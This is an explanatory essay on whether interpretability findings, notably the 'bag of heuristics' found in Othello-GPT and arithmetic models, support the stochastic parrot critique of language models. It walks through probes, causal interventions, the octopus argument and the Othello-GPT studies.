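# Do "bags of heuristics" inside language models support the stochastic parrot critique?

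## What is the dispute, and how can one look inside a language model?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. Large language models (LLMs) underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, made the well-known criticism that language models are "stochastic parrots", which stitch together linguistic forms by probability, without reference to meaning. In 2024 researchers who examined the internal workings of several models reported that some of their abilities rest on many narrow rules instead of one general procedure, an arrangement the researchers called a "bag of heuristics". Some readers take this as proof that the models are parrots. Others answer that enough narrow rules can together compute a model of the world that the text describes, and still others hold a view in between.

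### How a language model produces text

The fragment "The cat is on the", an example from Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, can illustrate the steps by which a language model processes text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units the model works on. Common words are usually one token each, while rarer words are split into pieces. For example, the software that prepares text for GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Numbers can split in odd places too. GPT-3 receives 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41", which Millière and Buckner count among the reasons such models can struggle with arithmetic on long numbers.

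The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so the vector at the final "the" can include information from "cat". The other part consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed function to it. The result is the neuron's activation, though researchers also use "activations" for all the intermediate numbers of a run. The weights are fixed after training, while the activations depend on the text the model is given.

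Each layer adds its output to the vectors it received, and so the contributions of many neurons pile up. From the last vector the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, with scores of 3 for "mat", 2 for "floor" and −1 for "moon". Their probabilities would be about 72, 27 and 1 per cent. If a neuron's activation added one point to the score for "floor", that token would become as likely as "mat". Researchers mean this kind of change in scores when they say that a neuron pushes the output one way.

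Training starts from random weights, so the first predictions are no better than chance. At each of billions of steps, the training program compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Developers of chatbots then usually train the model further, for example on human rankings of its answers. No one writes rules for the model by hand. Any rules the finished model follows are in its weights because they helped to reduce errors, and researchers have to find out afterwards what they are.

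### What the two sides disagree about

Does a system trained in this way learn only which words go together, or also something about what the words describe? The narrow answer is that it learns only surface statistics, which are patterns in which tokens occur near or after others that can be stated without mentioning what the text is about. For example, "mat" often follows "The cat is on the". Early n-gram models, which estimated the likelihood of word sequences from counts of word combinations, contained little else. The ambitious answer is that the network also builds a world model, an internal representation of the state or workings of what the data describe, and uses it to produce its outputs. For the sentence about the cat, this might be a representation of an animal resting on a surface, which would affect what the model predicts about the animal three sentences later.

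Researchers have no agreed definition of "world model". Melanie Mitchell, a complexity scientist, collects several in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025). They share the idea that a world model is a compressed representation that captures causes, and is more than a large set of associations. She also describes a scale by Jacob Andreas of MIT, which ranks models by the questions they can answer. For the solar system, the lowest level is a look-up table of stored answers. Next is a map, which shows which planet is closest to the sun. An orrery, a mechanical model with moving planets, can also show where the planets will be tomorrow, and a gravitational simulator can work out how the earth's orbit would change if the sun were five per cent heavier. Two people who disagree about whether an LLM has a world model may therefore agree about what the LLM can do, but use "world model" to mean different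 levels of this scale.

Specialists have disagreed for years. Melanie Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who holds that a network trained to predict the next word learns a compressed and usable representation of the world behind the text. She contrasts his view with that of Yann LeCun and Subbarao Kambhampati, who say LLMs succeed through approximate retrieval from a vast memorised store. In a 2022 survey, language-processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in a non-trivial sense.

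Developers train a language model to predict the next token, but this fact does not settle what the network computes to do the task well. Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the inference that a system cannot represent anything because it "only predicts the next token". A piano is a collection of hammers that strike strings, yet it produces harmony. By the same reasoning, good predictions do not establish that the network has a world model.

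### Three ways to find a weekday

Three accounts of what the network could be computing recur in this debate. We can distinguish them with the everyday task of working out what day of the week 14 March 2024 fell on.

Memorisation means storing the answers to particular inputs without a rule that covers new ones. Someone who has memorised the weekday of every date in 2024 can say that 14 March 2024 was a Thursday, but has no stored answer for 14 March 2025.

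A unified algorithm is one short procedure that covers all cases of a task. For example, one can find the weekday of a date by counting the days since a date whose weekday is known, dividing by seven, and moving forward from the known weekday by the remainder. The first of January 2024 was a Monday. From then to 14 March is 31 + 29 + 13 = 73 days, or ten weeks and three days, so 14 March was a Thursday. For 14 March 2025, the same procedure gives 438 days and a remainder of four, so the answer is Friday.

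A heuristic is a simple rule that responds to a limited pattern of inputs by pushing the output one way, and it may be wrong when used alone. Melanie Mitchell gives the example of a network that had learned to classify photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant. It was more likely to label a lesion malignant when the picture contained a ruler, because the malignant lesions in its training photographs had more often been photographed next to one.

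A bag of heuristics is many largely independent heuristics whose effects add up to the answer, with no single short procedure behind them. A simplified bag for the weekday task could have three rules, each of which adds a point to certain days when a date in 2024 fits its pattern.

| Pattern in the date | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 15 March | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
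| Even-numbered day, 8 to 14 March | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 14th of a month, January to April | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The rules single out Thursday only when they are added together. No rule applies to 14 August, so the bag gives no answer for that date. With several hundred more rules, it could cover the whole year, including dates whose answers nobody had stored, although its designer could never write the procedure in one line.

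On 14 March 2024 all three methods give the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which method produced it. Testing on new inputs helps, because memorisation should fail on them and a bag of heuristics should fail on those its rules don't cover. But it is hard to know which inputs are new to an LLM. Millière and Buckner note that the training text probably runs to trillions of tokens and may contain the test questions, and that deep networks can memorise randomly assigned labels for millions of examples. They also discuss the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that converses like an adult by retrieving replies written in advance for every possible exchange. Most philosophers would deny that this machine is intelligent, however good its conversation, because of how it arrives at its replies. Millière and Buckner argue that LLMs do more than this kind of retrieval,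 but they propose treating it as the default hypothesis, to be ruled out by evidence. They hold that behaviour alone cannot settle the question, so researchers need evidence about what happens inside the model.

### Probes and causal interventions

Anyone with full access to a network can read every activation in it, but the numbers come without labels. Researchers interpret them mainly with two tools.

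A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property from a network's activations. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a language model that correctly names weekdays for dates in many years represents leap years. She runs several thousand dates through the model, records the activations at one layer, and labels each record "leap year" or "ordinary year". She trains the probe on some of the years and tests it on the others. If it labels the unseen years far more accurately than chance, the activations contain information about leap years.

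However, the presence of a property in the model doesn't show that the model uses it to work out a weekday. The model may have learned the property as a by-product, for example because texts about leap years also mention the Olympic Games.

The probe itself is a further source of error. The year is part of the input, so the activations must encode its digits in some form. A powerful probe with several layers can learn from its training examples that years divisible by four are nearly always leap years, and then do the division itself. Its high score would reflect the probe's computation rather than the language model's. Researchers therefore tend to prefer linear probes, which only compare a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. They may also train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those too, its success with leap years is weak evidence that the model computed the property.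 Another check is to run the probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. These precautions make it more likely that the model itself extracted the property, but they cannot show that the model uses it.

To test whether the model uses the information, researchers perform causal interventions, in which they change or remove activations during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. They can set a neuron's activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, copy activations from a run on one text into a run on another, or shift the activations until the probe's reading flips. In the example, the researcher gives the model 14 March 2023, a Tuesday, and edits the activations so that the probe reads "leap year". A leap year has an extra day at the end of February, so a model that uses this information correctly should now answer "Wednesday". The same edit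 should not change the answer for 14 January 2023, a Saturday. If both predictions come true, that is strong evidence that the model uses the information, because an edit that merely damaged the network would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

Interventions can also mislead. A crude edit can put the network into a state that no real text would cause, and its behaviour there may not show how it normally works. If researchers remove a part and the network's behaviour doesn't change, another part may have compensated.

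Even if the leap-year experiment went perfectly, it would not show whether the model uses a unified algorithm or a bag of heuristics. A model that counts days would pass, and so would a model with hundreds of narrow rules, some of which respond to leap years. To tell these apart, researchers have to examine smaller parts of the model, such as individual neurons. They record which inputs activate a neuron and which outputs it makes more likely, predict which answers should go wrong without it, and then switch it off. The studies behind the phrase "bag of heuristics" depend on work at this level.

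### From the octopus to the quarrel of 2026

- 2020: Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published *Climbing towards NLU*, written, as Bender (2025) recalls in her lecture slides, in reaction to widespread claims that language models "understand" language. They imagined an intelligent octopus that has access only to the form of messages, and argued that it would learn only patterns in form.

- 2021: Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell presented the stochastic parrots paper at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

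- 2022: Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only on move sequences of the board game Othello, and reported that it represented the state of the board.

- 2024: One group of researchers described a bag of heuristics inside Othello-GPT, and another described one inside language models that do arithmetic.

- 2026: The quarrel over the phrase flared up again. In February the artist and writer Eryk Salvaggio defended the parrot description for AI agents in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026). By the end of March the researcher David Manheim had divided the critique into seven separate claims in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* (2026) and pronounced several of them dead. A September preprint, *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), reported that models could follow rules resembling those of invented languages even where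 the instructions cut against familiar patterns of text. Bender has not moved on the central point: in an interview with El Español, *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she maintained that readers imagine a mind behind the text and that no such mind exists.

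## What exactly does the stochastic parrot critique claim?

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from pages 616 and 617 of the 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, where they make several claims about what lies behind a model's text. Much of the paper concerns other matters, such as the energy that training consumes and the viewpoints that internet text overrepresents. Those concerns don't depend on how a model works inside, because even a network with a flawless model of the world would use electricity and could repeat slurs.

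### Five claims in one passage

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that text generated by a language model is not "grounded" in an intention to communicate, a model of the world or any idea of what the reader is thinking, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and the machine has no ability to do so. The paper attributes the text's apparent coherence to the reader's own linguistic competence and habit of looking for an intention behind words. It defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using "probabilistic information about how they combine", without reference to meaning.

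We can separate five claims:

1. **Stitching.** A language model assembles its output from linguistic forms it has observed, according to the probability that they go together.
2. **No world model.** No model of the world lies behind the text.
3. **No meaning.** The model has no access to meaning, because its training data hold only form.
4. **No intent.** Nothing in the model is trying to tell the reader something.
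5. **The reader's share.** The coherence that readers find in the text comes from the readers.

The stitching claim has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. This is the statistical sense of *stochastic*, which *In defense of stochastic parrots* illustrates with poker: the cards a player gets on one deal are random, but over many deals the hands follow a definite distribution. The weak reading is true of every language model, and would be true even of one that ran a gravitational simulator inside to work out its probabilities. The strong reading, which could be false, is that the probabilities themselves come from a record of which forms went together in the training text. People disagree about how the network arrives at its scores. Randomness has little to do with that disagreement, since a user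 can tell the software always to pick the top-scoring token, which removes the randomness without changing the network.

The claim about world models is harder to interpret. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, reads the passage sentence by sentence and asks what it would mean for text to be grounded in a model of the world. He allows that a language model has a model of "its own" world, a closed system of patterns in how people speak, and contrasts this with the state of our world. He adds that a chatbot that looks up a timetable to check whether a train has left still only receives more text and responds to it. He also points out that the claim is about what the text is grounded in, not everything the system contains.

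This last point is fair, but the claim can still be tested, since causal interventions can show whether the text depends on a representation inside the network. A live connection to the world seems unnecessary, since someone who has only read about Antarctica may have quite a good model of the place without one. The co-authors' remark about the reader's state of mind raises the same kind of question, since the reader is part of the world. Salvaggio, who defends the passage, finds that remark the hardest of the three to accept, because companies tune their models to the preferences of an imagined reader.

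Bender explained the reader's role more fully in El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026). People who know a language well stop noticing its form and experience the meaning directly. As they read, they automatically draw on what they know of the author's beliefs and ask what the author wanted to convey. They do the same with synthetic text, even though it has no such author. In the interview with El Español, she blamed companies for deliberately strengthening the illusion by having chatbots say "I" and, in some cases, display the pulsing dots that mean a person is typing in a messaging app.

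All this is plausible as psychology. But the co-authors say that readers contribute in this way however a text was produced, so they also do it when reading a letter from a friend. The reader's contribution therefore can't show on its own that language models lack anything. It also can't account for all the coherence in their output. A computer program written by a model can run without any reader interpreting it charitably.

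### The octopus argument

The claim that models have no access to meaning rests on a 2020 paper by Bender and Alexander Koller. In the paper's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting statistical patterns. In time it can predict how B will answer A, and one day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

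The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one, and asks how it worked out. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It can reply "Cool idea, great job!", as B used to on similar occasions, and A may be satisfied, but only because A supplies the meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who asks for help making a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus has nothing useful to offer here.

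The argument behind the story has three premises.

- **Premise 1.** The training data of a language model consist only of form, meaning the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file.
- **Premise 2.** Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language, and to understand an expression is to get from the form to that something.
- **Premise 3.** A learner that receives only the forms cannot learn the relation.

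Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only to predict form cannot learn meaning, even in principle, however much text it processes.

They state the second premise formally. Let E be the set of expressions of a language and I the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. Meaning is then a relation

M ⊆ E × I

that contains every pair (e, i) such that a speaker can use expression e to evoke intent i. Understanding is the step from e to i. The pairs are many-to-many. "It's cold in here" can convey a complaint or a request to close the window, and a listener has to find out which. The intents concern things outside language, in this case a window and a draught.

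Developers of older chatbots supplied such pairs by hand. *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender, 2024) describes how they listed a limited range of "user intents", the expressions people might use for each, and the action the system should take. A language model's training data include no such list. The older chatbots were brittle and slow to extend, but users could easily tell what they could do.

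### Objections to the premises

One objection to the first premise is that ordinary text contains more than form. In the simplest version, which Salvaggio raises himself, the 2021 passage seems wrong about the training data because much of the internet consists of people sharing thoughts with a listener. He answers that the data preserve the form of these exchanges without the intent behind them.

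Programming is a harder case. Bender and Koller imagine a system that trains on all the Java code on GitHub without ever seeing a program run, and then has to execute one. They think it would be unreasonable to expect success. But the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair expressions with their expected results, for instance by checking that a function called with 2 and 2 returns 4. Bender and Koller concede that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from such pairs, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret unit tests. That reply looks weak for a next-token predictor, because training pushes the model towards "4" at the right place in the test whether or not anyone has told it what a test is. The premise is therefore at best partly true for Java, though it is more plausible for "coconut", because no text includes an actual coconut.

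The second premise is Bender and Koller's definition of meaning, and philosophers have long had others. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in his later work, located the meaning of expressions in their use, the roles they play in activities such as warning, joking or giving orders. On this view, one can argue that text contains many examples of use, and that a learner with enough text might pick up the roles. But the computer scientist Enzo Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also starts from Wittgenstein and concludes that language models stand outside meaning altogether, because use requires taking part in a practice where others can correct you. So rejecting Bender and Koller's definition isn't enough to show that language models can learn meaning.

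The third premise matters most for the study of heuristics. Patterns of form depend partly on what people talk about. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Julia Witte Zimmerman and her colleagues argue that statistical likelihood often corresponds to meaning, so a learner may form abstractions about meaning because they are useful compressions for predicting text. Suppose a learner receives only dates and the names of their weekdays. It could work out that the names repeat every seven days and that some Februaries have an extra day. It would then have the structure of the calendar right without ever having experienced a day.

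The example separates two parts of "meaning": structure, which is how the things that words stand for relate to one another, and reference, which is the connection between a word and the thing itself. The octopus argument is strong on reference, because an octopus that has only overheard telegrams could not pick a coconut out of a row of objects. It is weak on structure, because nothing in it prevents the octopus from inferring that ropes bear weight, that coconuts fall, or that the second island lies north of the first. A system could lack meaning in Bender and Koller's sense and still have a world model, so the claim about meaning does not imply the claim about world models. The two claims appear close together in the 2021 passage, and readers often treat them as one.

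In her slides, Bender (2026) responds to an objection based on human perception. Its proponents say that people can form concepts without any particular sense, so it would be "modality chauvinism" to demand sight or hearing of a language model. They cite Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Daniel Kish, a blind man who finds his way by echoes. Bender replies that the comparison demeans blind and deafblind people, who have inner lives and relationships, by likening them to something that is patently not human. She found the argument as recently as 2026, in a comment in *Nature*. The argument also doesn't show that a learner can do without all the senses, even if no single one is necessary. Keller learned words by touch, with a teacher. In slides for another lecture, Bender makes the related point that babies can't learn a language just by hearing it on television or radio, because interaction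 is key.

Bender and Koller predict that their octopus will fail as soon as A needs help with something new, such as using sticks to fend off a bear. Present-day chatbots give sensible suggestions when people ask about bears and sticks. This is evidence against the view that learning from form would produce only small talk. It is weaker evidence against the argument itself, because the octopus had overheard only two people, while an LLM has been trained on a large part of the internet, which surely includes advice on bears. As with the weekday of 14 March, we can't tell from a good answer alone how the system found it.

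### Only a description?

In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us, but they lack fundamental qualities*, Bender described the phrase "stochastic parrot" as "a way to make vivid the notion that these systems are not understanding". The interview article by Bender, Costello and colleagues likewise discusses it as a metaphor, along with the effects of metaphors on public debate. On this reading, the phrase illustrates a conclusion that the octopus argument is meant to have already established, so it would be odd to treat it as a scientific hypothesis and look for an experiment that refutes it.

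The phrase also applies only to language models, not to AI in general. According to Salvaggio, Bender and Margaret Mitchell both wrote updates on it in 2026, and Mitchell's is titled *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot*. The 2021 paper already had this narrower scope, since the subject of its famous sentence is "an LM". Bender and colleagues use that term for systems trained to predict strings, that is, to estimate how likely a token is given the text around it. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denies that "AI" refers to any coherent set of technologies and lists some of the unrelated things it covers, including programs that calculate the shape of a protein and systems that choose moves in Go, which it would make no sense to call parrots.

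The critique's scope also limits how far the evidence applies. Othello-GPT predicts sequences of moves in a board game, not linguistic forms. Findings about it can show what this kind of training is able to produce, but we would need separate evidence that the same thing happens in a model trained on English.

It is reasonable to treat the phrase as only a description when it comes to the claims about intent and the reader's share. That isn't enough for the claims about stitching and the absence of a world model, because a description can be false. An anatomist can show, for example, that it is wrong to describe a whale as a fish. Likewise, the claim that a system strings together observed forms by how often they combine is about how the system works, which researchers can examine. The co-authors also infer that the text "can't have been" grounded in a world model or an intent, because of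 what the training data lacked. A network that had formed a representation of something its training data never showed would be a counterexample to that inference, however we treat the metaphor.

Bender's remarks sometimes go beyond metaphor. In a November 2024 lecture, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she told students that when an LLM's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the models to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives one of twenty fixed answers to any question. Taken literally, this is wrong. An LLM's answers vary with the question and are right far more often than a Magic 8 Ball's could be, since the toy is no more likely to answer yes when yes is correct.

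A more charitable reading is that training rewards likely text, so truth is a by-product. Even on this reading, the remark can be tested against evidence. If a network contains a mechanism that adds numbers correctly, it doesn't get sums right by chance, even though nobody trained it for truth. "By chance" is more accurate if the network has only stored the sums in its training text, at least for sums it has never seen.

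### The strong hypothesis, and who holds it

Zimmerman and her colleagues define and test a claim that people often take the phrase "stochastic parrot" to imply, rather than asking what the phrase originally meant. Their "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis" is that a model's behaviour can ultimately be explained by token co-occurrence, surface-level patterns of syntax and similar regularities among symbols. Its adherents may grant that LLMs do more than repeat their training text word for word, but they deny that a system which learns from text in this way can get from such patterns to abstraction. Because this is a claim about what is possible, a single clear counterexample refutes it, and Zimmerman and her colleagues designed their experiments to find one.

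The strong hypothesis is a more precise version of the stitching claim, and it entails that there is no world model. It does not cover intent or the reader's contribution to meaning. It also depends on which patterns count as superficial. Zimmerman and colleagues admit that no clear line separates superficial patterns from abstract ones, and that if patterns of any kind count, nearly everything in their paper is pattern matching too. They present their result as evidence of some abstraction that depends on meaning, not of humanlike understanding. Bender could fully accept that result without changing her position on intent.

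Zimmerman and colleagues attribute the strong hypothesis mainly to common usage. They mention the nickname "spicy autocorrect" and a comparison they met in academic settings, in which deep learning is like a photograph. A photograph assembles meaningful patterns out of light without any contact with what the patterns mean. Newspapers also come close to the strong hypothesis. El País, for example, explains the parrot metaphor by saying that the models repeat their training data probabilistically, which is cruder than anything in the 2021 passage.

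Scholarly defenders of the phrase who hold the hypothesis as worded are harder to find. Salvaggio wrote in February 2026 that "the frame holds" for AI agents, describing parrots as systems that reproduce statistically likely patterns. But he also granted there that the new systems are more capable, and said that critics can discuss what models should not do without denying what they can do. By October his working definition had become systems that produce fluent text without informed intention or accountability. That is mostly the claim about intent, and no discovery about circuits would affect it.

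Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, are closer to the strong version. They contrast statistical pattern-matching with the grounded, iterative processes they consider to be thinking, and they want people to use the parrot metaphor "with mechanistic precision". Yet they also say that the issue is in what sense LLMs work and who pays for it, rather than whether they work. Yann LeCun and Subbarao Kambhampati make the most similar claim about mechanism, describing LLMs as doing approximate retrieval from a vast store, but they don't rely on the parrot metaphor.

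The strong hypothesis is therefore a fair target because it is a popular view, but refuting it would refute only one reading of two of the critique's five claims.

### Would a world model bring meaning?

According to Fenoglio, an LLM would be no closer to meaning even if researchers found a complete and detailed model of the world inside it. He draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment. Others may ask the speaker for reasons, and the speaker has to answer for the consequences. Meaning arises in this practice of keeping track of who is committed to what. When a human talks with an LLM, only the human takes part in the practice. The human judges whether the output is correct, bears the responsibility for acting on it, and decides whether it counts for anything. A more capable LLM doesn't change the human's role, but makes it easier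 to forget.

Fenoglio calls a world model "a representation without a practice". He applies this even to an architecture LeCun has proposed, which would be designed to discard detail and keep only what matters for the task. That selectivity looks rather like what Wittgenstein found in human language, where what is relevant depends on the situation. But Fenoglio argues that an engineer has fixed in advance what matters, and that nothing in the system itself determines whether it has discarded the right things.

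Following Wittgenstein, he holds that a machine can produce outputs that match the rules of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires a community that can assess the performance. On his view, it doesn't matter for meaning whether researchers find that a network adds by one general procedure or by hundreds of narrow rules, because the network would fail this test either way.

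This immunity also weakens the position. Fenoglio acknowledges that no behavioural evidence can meet his criterion, because it concerns a system's place in a practice, not its abilities. Even when models interact and settle on shared conventions, he says, these are stable patterns that become norms only when humans take them up. Skeptics who adopt his criterion therefore can't cite heuristics as support for it. Much of the debate is also about something more modest than standing in a community. A weather simulation makes no assertions and isn't accountable to anyone, but it represents the weather well enough for us to plan a harvest. Even if Fenoglio is right about meaning, we can still ask whether language models contain similar representations.

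### What evidence from inside a model can reach

Researchers who look for an answer have to be careful with names. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) recalls a 1976 warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a programmer who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to show. He should call it "G0034" and see whether he can still convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding. The same warning applies to labelling a set of activations a "world model" or a "mere heuristic". The five claims differ greatly in how far probes and causal interventions can test them.

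| Claim | Does evidence from inside bear on it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stitching | Directly | On the strong reading, the scores come from records of which forms go together. Researchers can trace how a network computes its scores and compare. |
| 2. No world model | Directly | Probes can look for a representation of the situation that a text describes, and interventions can test whether the output depends on it. |
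| 3. No meaning | In part | Such evidence can show that training on form alone yields structure that matches the world, which would weaken Bender and Koller's third premise. It cannot connect the word "coconut" to coconuts, and on Fenoglio's view no internal structure amounts to meaning. |
| 4. No intent | Hardly | Researchers might find a representation of the reader, or of a goal. Whether this amounts to wanting to tell someone something depends on what an intention is, and activations do not settle that. |
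| 5. The reader's share | Hardly | The claim is about people. Experiments on how readers interpret text can test it, whatever goes on in the network that produced the text. |

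## What was found inside a model trained on Othello?

Othello-GPT is convenient for testing the claims about stitching and world models. Its training data were only lists of moves from the board game Othello, so the "world" behind them is small, and anyone who knows the rules can work out the state of the board after each move. Researchers published three main studies of the network between 2022 and 2024, and each changed the conclusion about what it had learned.

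### What a list of moves leaves out

Othello is a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. These studies label the rows with letters from the top and the columns with numbers, so B4 is directly below A4. The game begins with discs in the middle, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it and another of the player's discs enclose an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line of enemy discs. The enclosed discs flip to the player's colour. A player who can't flip anything has to pass.

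Suppose Black opens with C5. The white disc on D5 now lies between black discs on C5 and E5, so it turns black. White replies with C4, which traps the black disc on D4 between C4 and E4 and turns it white. The record of the game so far, "C5, C4", includes neither D5 nor D4, though the discs on both squares have changed colour. A disc may change colour several more times later in the game.

The legal moves depend on these colours. A network that receives only the record must either reconstruct the colours in some way or rely on how often certain moves follow others.

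### A board in the activations

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million synthetic Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each of the 60 squares where players can place a disc had its own token, and nothing in the input indicated that C4 lies below B4. On new games, the trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

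To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5. Black has four possible opening moves, so this removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. The copy's error rate was still only 0.02 per cent on sequences it had never seen, so memorising whole games can't explain its performance. The result is still compatible with a bag of heuristics, because rules that each respond to a few squares would also work after an unfamiliar opening.

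Next, Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20 per cent at every layer. Nonlinear probes, which had one hidden layer, were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time at the best layer. On a network with random weights, the same kind of probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time. The untrained network's activations also preserve some information about the moves, so a probe that was working out the board by itself should have done much better on them.

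To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, then checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. After "C5, C4", for example, Black may play B3, C3, D3, E3 or F3. If the disc on D4 were black instead of white, D3 would be illegal, while B4 and F4 would become legal. So if the network uses the representation being edited, changing D4 from white to black should remove D3 from the predictions and add B4 and F4.

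In 1,000 such tests, Li and colleagues compared the network's most likely moves with the legal moves on the edited board and counted every move that was missing or wrongly included. They found an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 tests, the edited board was one that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. This second set is more telling because no training game could have shown the network which moves follow these boards, so it can't have been relying on remembered continuations.

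### "Mine" and "yours"

The failure of the linear probes left a doubt about the first study because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a nonlinear probe might compute the board itself instead of reading it from the network. The random-weights control and the edits were evidence against this, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler answer. They used the same trained network but changed the labels for their linear probes from "black", "white" and "empty" to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is.

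| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy at any layer |
|---|---|---|
| None: always guess the likeliest state | black, white, empty | 61.8% |
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

The labels make such a difference because of what a linear probe can compute. Let s be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The colour of the disc, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

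c = s × t

If the network stores s, the value for a disc that stays black all game changes sign every turn. To recover the disc's colour, a probe has to multiply s by t. A linear probe cannot do this, because no choice of weights gives the right answer for all four combinations of s and t. A nonlinear probe can learn the multiplication, so the probes in the 2022 study probably did some of the computing themselves, but only this last step.

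The relabelling made the finding much stronger, since a linear probe has little capacity to compute flips. It also made edits simpler, because Nanda and colleagues only had to add a fixed vector to the activations at each layer to change a disc from "yours" to "mine". The network's predictions then had 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without an edit. A network may therefore represent something that a probe misses because of how researchers labelled it. Someone who had tried only linear probes for black and white might well have concluded that Othello-GPT had no accurate board.

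Nanda and colleagues checked at which layer the network's board state and its legal moves each became correct. From about the thirtieth move, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. This doesn't fit a simple account in which the network first computes the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so a cruder cue, such as whether enemy discs surround the square, might often be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in this phase, so it seems to use the board alongside any such shortcuts.

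### A neuron that watches A4

Neither study explained how the network gets from a list of moves to a board. In July 2024, four researchers published an interim report on this question on an online forum. They could use the linear probes to measure how much each neuron contributes to the reading "C4 is mine", because a weighted sum splits into parts. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT works out the board with a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that are each tied to a small part of the board.

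Their most detailed example is a neuron in the second layer. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". "Theirs" is the same label as "yours" above, and after a move it refers to the player who has just moved. The rule makes sense because A4 is on the top edge of the board, and a disc placed there often encloses enemy discs in the column below and so captures them.

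Two invented positions illustrate how the rule works. In both, Black has just played A4 and White is about to move. In the first, A4 and the black disc on D4 enclose the white discs on B4 and C4. In the second, A4 is legal only because it and the black disc on C6 enclose a white disc diagonally, on B5. The column below A4 holds four white discs and then an empty square, so none of those discs flip.

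| Square | First position: before → after A4 | Correct label for White | Second position: before → after A4 | Correct label for White | Neuron's push in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B4 | white → black | theirs | white → white | mine | theirs |
| C4 | white → black | theirs | white → white | mine | theirs |
| D4 | black → black | theirs | white → white | mine | theirs |
| E4 | black → black | theirs | white → white | mine | none |
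| F4 | empty → empty | empty | empty → empty | empty | none |

The neuron gives the same push in both positions because it responds to whether B4 and C4 are occupied, regardless of who owns them. That push is correct for all three squares in the first position and wrong for all three in the second. Other contributions have to outweigh it for the network to get the second position right.

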